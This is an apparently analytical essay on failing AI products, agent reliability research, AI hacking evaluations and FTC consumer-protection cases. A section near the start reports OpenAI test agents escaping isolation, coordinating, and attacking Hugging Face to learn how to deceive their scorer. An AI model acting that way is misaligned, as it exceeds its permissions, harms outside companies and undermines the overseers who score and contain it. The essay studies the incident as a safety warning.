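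The contributors found the category of impossible tasks harder to apply to language models. At first, these models could not deal with events after their training ended, but developers reduced the problem by letting them retrieve information from databases. Some models also confused advice to do something with advice not to do it, as in the 2022 paper's example of the Google query about seizures. This may have improved simply because newer models were more capable. A task will stay impossible if nothing connects the data to the answer, as with reading criminality from a face, but other tasks described as impossible can become possible within a year or two.

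### The attack on Hugging Face and the Zero Energy test

The judgement that fear of losing control was extremely premature became outdated in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from the evaluation organization METR and one from the safety research group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their recorded reasoning included acknowledgements that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

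The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more material than they could read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the counts are approximate. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but the investigators write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. Neither limitation puts the main finding in doubt.

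The agents were clearly capable, and together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. They also failed to do what OpenAI intended, partly because of an ordinary product fault. Many of them had impossible tasks, because the test's developers had not realized that the weakness they were asking agents to exploit could not be exploited. In the 2022 taxonomy, a system with an impossible task produces worthless answers. These agents instead looked for ways to deceive the program that scored them, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think the attack's main purpose was to learn how the scoring worked.

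The search rested on the mistaken assumption that the scorer would check how the agents had obtained their answers. The agents had found a way to produce the right answers within hours, and the investigators understand that OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. A system that worked better, in either sense, might not have attacked Hugging Face.

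One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Hundreds of agents had acted together against an outside company without anyone's permission. The incident fell short of loss of control as the 2024 report had defined it, because the agents' activity fell away within days and society could still constrain them. But after it, a policymaker could no longer set aside the concern about loss of control because AI was not yet capable enough to justify it.

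The other major result of 2026 mainly concerns misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing how well a model can hack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest range so far, a company network with stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July experiments, never succeeded.

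AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result does not show what the public versions will do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons not to expect the same success rate against a well-defended company. But they don't invalidate the comparison with April, when the first model to finish an easier AISI range, Claude Mythos Preview, did so in only 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported at the time. The Astra models were also doing what the testers had asked, so their success is evidence of ability but not of misalignment.

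The April figure also shows why a standard for products is a poor guide to danger. Few companies would buy software that failed seven times in ten. But an attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders who noticed an early failure could lower those odds. Even so, an attacker may need only one success, so a system can become a useful weapon well before it is reliable enough for customers, who need nearly every run to succeed.

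### Reliability since 2024

The 2022 paper's concern has held up best on dependability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 problems from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made the software tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked each model how confident it was in its result.

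The team calculated 12 measures from these runs, in four groups. Consistency is whether repeated runs turn out alike, and robustness is whether performance holds up under changed conditions. Predictability is whether a model's stated confidence matches its results. Safety is defined narrowly here, as how often an agent breaks rules, such as a requirement to verify a customer's identity, and how much harm results. The overall score averages the first three groups. The team reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

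To measure consistent outcomes, the team takes the share of runs that succeed on each task, p, calculates (2p − 1)², and averages the results over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Suppose that one agent always completes the same 60% of its tasks and never completes the others, while another completes every task in three runs out of five. Both have a success rate of 60%, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.04. An employer could give the first agent the tasks it can do and keep the rest for people, but nobody would know which of the second agent's results to check.

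Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but some did markedly worse when the same request was reworded. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA models got no better at telling which tasks they had failed. Models broke rules much less often over time, and their most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

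Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they ran each set with only one kind of supporting software. The newest models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the ones that solved Zero Energy. Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest that a newer model can be very consistent at a hard task, although a model with a true success rate of 78% would also succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20. Rabanser and colleagues reject the argument that capable models will become reliable without special effort. They grant that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but they expect models to stay well short of perfect accuracy on realistic tasks for the foreseeable future.

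AISI's measurements of hacking ability are more favorable. They track the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate it grows almost sixfold in a year. The two findings are compatible, because a model can become reliable on tasks that used to be hard while remaining erratic on those at the edge of its ability. Buyers will therefore notice the improvement in routine work, but may see little change if they keep giving agents harder jobs.

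OpenAI's estimates show the same unevenness within one workplace. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how much coding agents were speeding up the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Between March and October, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are a vendor's estimates for its own product, and because they are averages, they don't show whether an agent that succeeds at a task today would succeed at it again tomorrow. They are still more useful to a buyer than a single score, because they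 show that an agent that is good at monitoring training runs can't yet be relied on to write the code that serves models unaided.

Researchers concerned with powerful AI have begun to study this unevenness as a safety problem. In the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call models "jagged" because they perform at expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. They propose measuring each model's profile of strengths and weaknesses, and argue that these profiles matter for safety and governance as well as usability. Such a profile would also provide the evidence the 2022 paper demands about what a product can do, without assuming that weakness in one area implies weakness in another.

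Greater reliability would not by itself make a capable agent safe. Rabanser and colleagues did not measure alignment, and they warn that an agent may score well on their reliability measures and still pursue goals its user never intended. If its goal were harmful, consistency would make the harm more likely to recur, and robustness would make the agent harder to disrupt.

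## How the argument fits consumer protection law, and what the FTC did

Raji and colleagues argue that lawyers already know what to do about products that fail, including AI products that don't work. In such cases, they write, "suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find." Much of that authority belongs to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency with the broadest remit. Section 5 of the FTC Act lets it act against deceptive or unfair business practices, with a separate legal test for each.

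### Deception and unfairness

A practice is deceptive if it involves a misleading claim that is material, meaning likely to affect what a consumer decides. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was deceived. The claim can be explicit, as in a sales brochure, or implied, as when a product's design suggests a function it lacks.

FTC doctrine also requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. Raji and colleagues don't discuss this rule, but it helps their case considerably. A company that advertises an accuracy figure without having tested it breaks the law even if the figure turns out to be right. The rule also avoids their difficulty in defining a working product. The FTC asks what a reasonable customer would take the advertisement to mean and whether the seller had evidence for it, so it doesn't have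 to decide what the product ought to do.

Unfairness is harder to prove. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury, consumers must have no reasonable way to avoid that injury, and the benefits must not outweigh it. The last condition brings back the weighing of harms against benefits that Raji and colleagues hoped to avoid, unless the product has no benefits.

Two types of failure in the 2022 paper, impossible tasks and communication failures, fit the deception test best because the seller has usually promised something the product can't do. No seller could have sound evidence that software detects criminality in faces, for example. Engineering failures fit less well, because a badly built product deceives nobody unless someone has made a claim about it. The FTC would need to find an implied claim or prove unfairness. For failures that appear only after deployment,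 Raji and colleagues rely on an analogy with data security, where the FTC has sued companies for leaving customers' data open to unknown hackers. By the same reasoning, a company could be responsible for an AI failure that an outsider triggered, if the failure was foreseeable and harmful.

A list of AI actions that the FTC (2025) compiled that January includes an unfairness case much like the ones Horowitz and his co-authors had in mind. The FTC's 2023 complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid alleged that it had used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters, without first checking how accurate the software was. Employees followed, searched or publicly accused people whom the software had wrongly matched. In one five-day period, the software produced more than 900 alerts, in over 130 stores, for a single person's picture. Shoppers could hardly avoid the injury,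 since Rite Aid did not tell them about the system. The company settled and agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid used the software but did not sell it, so the FTC can bring an unfairness claim against a business that has not advertised an AI product.

### Liability and warranty since 2022

Product liability law lets people sue the maker or seller of a defective product that injured them, even if they never bought it. In 2022 Raji and colleagues reported that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict and that, apart from a stray comment in one appeal, no court had called software a "product" at all. Courts had also tended to treat the harm from bad software as financial loss, which belongs to contract law. The legal scholar Bryan Choi had argued that no amount of testing can guarantee that complex code is free of bugs, so a court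 can't easily say how much testing is enough. Raji and colleagues replied that the cases they discussed were simpler. Courts increasingly accept circumstantial evidence of a defect when a product "fails to perform its manifestly intended function", and this would cover a system that fails at its basic job.

The first part of that account is now out of date. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot app after a teenager's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for a fatal 2019 crash involving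 its Autopilot driving software, and awarded about $243 million against the company. Raji and colleagues had expected software inside a physical product to be the easier case. US law on standalone software has moved toward their position but remains unsettled.

The European Union has gone further through legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Courts must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, which is close to the US doctrine that Raji and colleagues hoped to use. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not compensate someone for a false bill like those MiDAS issued.

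Under US warranty law, goods come with an implied promise that they are fit for their ordinary purpose, and sometimes with a second promise that they suit a particular purpose the buyer has explained to the seller. Raji and colleagues write that AI that doesn't work "will breach both these warranties." This is too confident, because sellers can disclaim implied warranties in the contract, as software companies routinely do, and a subscription to an online service may not count as goods. Even a buyer who wins generally recovers about the price of the product. A fraud claim allows larger awards but requires a knowing misrepresentation, and Raji and colleagues concede that their examples do not clearly show one.

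### Influence and resemblance

The FTC came closest to the paper's argument eight months after the paper appeared, in *Keep your AI claims in check* (Atleson, 2023), a post on the agency's business blog. Atleson, an attorney in the FTC's advertising division, reminded companies that the agency had already warned them about biased tools, then added that some AI products "might not even work as advertised in the first place," whatever other harm they did. The law firm Cooley's summary, *FTC Warns to Keep Your AI Claims in Check in New AI* (2023), presented this as a change from earlier guidance, which had concentrated on bias.

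Other parts of the post also resemble the paper. Atleson warned against claiming that a product can do something beyond the current ability of any AI, such as making trustworthy predictions of human behavior. This is close to the paper's category of impossible tasks. Atleson also told companies "don't make the claim" that an AI product beats an ordinary one if proof is impossible to get. Companies could not escape responsibility, Atleson wrote, by blaming an outside developer or calling the technology a "black box".

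But the text of the post does not name the paper or its authors, and Atleson wrote that its message was "not new". The post refers readers to guidance from April 2021, more than a year before the paper, in which the FTC told companies not to overpromise what their algorithms could do.

Atleson had also written about faulty AI before the paper was public. On June 16, 2022, the FTC sent Congress a report on using AI against online harms such as fraud and deepfakes. When announcing the report, the FTC said AI tools can be "inaccurate, biased, and discriminatory by design". Khan (2022), in *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, thanked Atleson for "primarily authoring" it. The paper went online four days after the report was sent, so the report could have drawn only on a draft. Atleson may have read the paper before writing the 2023 post, but could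 also have reached the same view without it.

The FTC probably influenced the paper too. Selbst, one of its four authors, developed the legal argument with Solon Barocas in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which began from the FTC's announcements that it meant to act against discriminatory AI. They argued that Section 5 could cover what discrimination law mostly can't, such as vendors of biased software and consumer products that work less well for some groups. Scholars and FTC staff were therefore working on the same problem at the same time. The earlier paper and the FTC emphasized such similar points that the paper plausibly helped sharpen the agency's message, but the cases that followed rest on advertising law that is decades older, and the FTC could have brought them without the paper.

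### DoNotPay and Workado

In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases about AI. One was against DoNotPay, a subscription service that advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer" and said its customers could produce valid legal documents in no time. According to the FTC's complaint, the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's and had not hired lawyers to check it. DoNotPay also offered to scan small businesses' websites for legal violations, but the FTC said this feature did not work as promised.

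DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. It may no longer claim to perform like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The FTC did not have to count how many of the documents were bad, because the lack of testing was enough to support its case. This makes such cases quick to bring, but it also leaves this one without an error rate.

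The FTC also brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado advertised the tool as "98 percent" accurate and said it was developed using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025). The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, and that independent testing on general text had found it 53% accurate. Guessing would average 50% on a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts.

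The FTC's order bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detection products without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. It did not have to pay anything. In the 2022 taxonomy, its product would fall under both overstated claims and failures outside the conditions developers prepared for. Atleson had also covered the second problem in the post, calling performance claims deceptive if they hold only for certain users or under certain conditions.

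Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's allegations. The reported 53% is still much better evidence than a press story about one mistake, because it comes from a test that counted successes as well as failures.

Other cases applied the same rule to different claims. The FTC's *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* (2025) mentions several companies that said AI would help people start a business or make money. It also mentions IntelliVision, which the FTC said lacked evidence for advertising its face recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. A company that advertises fairness therefore needs evidence for that claim, just as it does for accuracy, so the FTC can act on bias without deciding which definition of fairness is correct.

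### The FTC under Ferguson

The FTC continued to pursue this kind of case under Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump made chairman in January 2025. It finalized the DoNotPay order that February and brought the Workado case in April. It also deleted some of the previous leadership's posts on AI, which had no effect on the orders they described. Bellan (2025), in *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source*, lists three deleted posts, including *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* but not Atleson's 2023 post.

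The Commission withdrew one order from Operation AI Comply. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input, and in 2024 the FTC alleged that this helped people post fake ones. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In December 2025 the Commission set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not shown a violation of Section 5 and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The alleged harm came from the tool writing convincing reviews, not from it working badly, so the withdrawal is little evidence of whether the FTC will pursue companies whose products fail.

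A larger change came in July 2026, when the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy and Output* (2026) contrasts it with the agency's earlier AI work, which was largely about companies' claims for their products. An executive order had told the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when state laws require developers to alter their models' outputs. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC reasons that people generally use AI to get accurate results, so a company that deliberately steers a model away from what its customers reasonably expect may be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The FTC also argues that federal law can override state laws that conflict with it in this way.

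Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions should know if its designers gave it objectives they wouldn't expect. Sayyed finds that several parts of the proposal follow settled Section 5 principles but others depart from them significantly. In a joint comment published by EFF (2026), the advocacy groups Electronic Frontier Foundation, Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future reject the FTC's description of AI models as distilling "all of human knowledge". They say that language models represent statistical patterns in text, and that text reflects only part of how people use language.

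The proposal is open to the criticism that Raji and colleagues made of fairness research. Saying that a change suppresses accuracy assumes that the model was accurate to begin with. A hiring tool that predicts nothing loses no accuracy when its vendor adjusts it to select men and women at equal rates. If the tool predicts performance, the adjustment might make it worse, and an employer who wasn't told about it could have a fair complaint. The two cases call for different treatment, and only a test of the unaltered tool can tell them apart. The FTC demands that kind of evidence from advertisers, and it would be consistent to demand it here before calling a state's requirement a threat to accuracy.

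### Harms that Section 5 misses

Section 5 covers commerce, and the FTC does not supervise how states and counties run their programs. It therefore cannot act on some of the worst cases in the 2022 paper, including MiDAS and Idaho's Medicaid formula, or on Allegheny County's use of its screening tool. It can act against a company that misleads a public buyer. In 2024 it alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well its security scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects, and the settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. But a similar case would not have helped the people accused through MiDAS, because, according to the vendor, the system did what Michigan had asked for.

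Raji and colleagues recommend state consumer protection laws as a second route. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised its software to hospitals with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases*, Atleson (2025) expected that states might do more about exaggerated AI claims and noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission was still pursuing them. However, state laws are mostly useful against the same kind of conduct, and a state attorney general may be reluctant to sue the state's own agencies.

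A vendor can also advertise a harmful product honestly. It could disclose that 79% of the people its tool flags will not do what the tool predicts, and a court or an employer could buy it anyway. The buyer would not have been deceived, so the people flagged would have to rely on the ban on unfair practices, if a business was using the tool, or on discrimination law or due process.

The penalties are also light. Raji and colleagues noted that the FTC can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 and usually relies on long-running settlements, with fines if the company breaks them. They also noted that the FTC had made no new rules against unfair or deceptive practices since 1980. It has made some since, including an August 2024 rule against fake reviews that allows fines for knowing violations. That rule does not cover claims about how well an AI product performs.

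Even a successful case may leave the product on the market. Workado can keep selling its detector as long as it can support any accuracy claims it makes. The order protects people deciding whether to pay for the tool, but it doesn't help a writer already accused of using AI by a Workado customer.
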